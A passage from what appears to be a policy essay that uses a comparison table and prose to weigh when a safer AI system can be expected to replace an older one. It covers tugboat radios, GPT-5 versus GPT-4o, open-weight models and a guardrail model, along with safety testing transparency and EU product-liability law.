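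| Condition | Radios on tugs | Updated GPT-5 in place of GPT-4o | Safer open-weight model | Scientist AI as a guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable benefit | Yes | Most users switched, some disagreed | Often, for honest users | Unproven |
| Bearable cost | Yes | Yes | Often | Unknown |
| Measurable safety | Yes | Partly | Partly, but users can remove safeguards | Not yet |
| Old system can be withdrawn | The owner could fit a radio | Yes | No | An agent's developer could add it to a hosted agent |
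| Someone able to insist | Courts | OpenAI, perhaps under pressure from courts | Nobody, for private copies | Nobody yet |

In late 2026, safeguards that developers can add to an existing model most easily offer comparable benefit at a bearable cost. A customer loses little if her coding agent runs under closer monitoring, but may lose a lot if she has to switch to a different kind of AI. Smaller developers may still struggle to afford a safeguard, and they also need access to it. If a company keeps its best methods secret, critics will find it harder to expect its rivals to use them.

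A chatbot's safety is harder to measure than whether a radio received the forecast. OpenAI and an outside group reached different conclusions about two versions of ChatGPT within the same month. Kierans and colleagues point out that developers' secrecy about their tests makes safety claims hard to verify. Independent testers could help by running the same conversations through every major chatbot, including older ones still in use, and publishing the results with dates, though this would help less with rare dangers.

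Developers regularly withdraw hosted models, but a higher standard for open-weight models can apply only to new releases.

The power to insist on a safer alternative is probably the weakest condition. Customers have some power, but in August 2025 they used it to bring back an older model. Developers can raise their own standards and later lower them. Courts can go further, but only after someone has suffered harm and can trace it to a particular product, which is difficult when criminals hide which AI model they used. The European Union's new directive will make this somewhat easier by letting courts order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But only individuals can claim for their own injuries, and the directive does not cover property used exclusively for work. A company that loses its business systems to an AI-assisted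 attack would have to rely on other laws.
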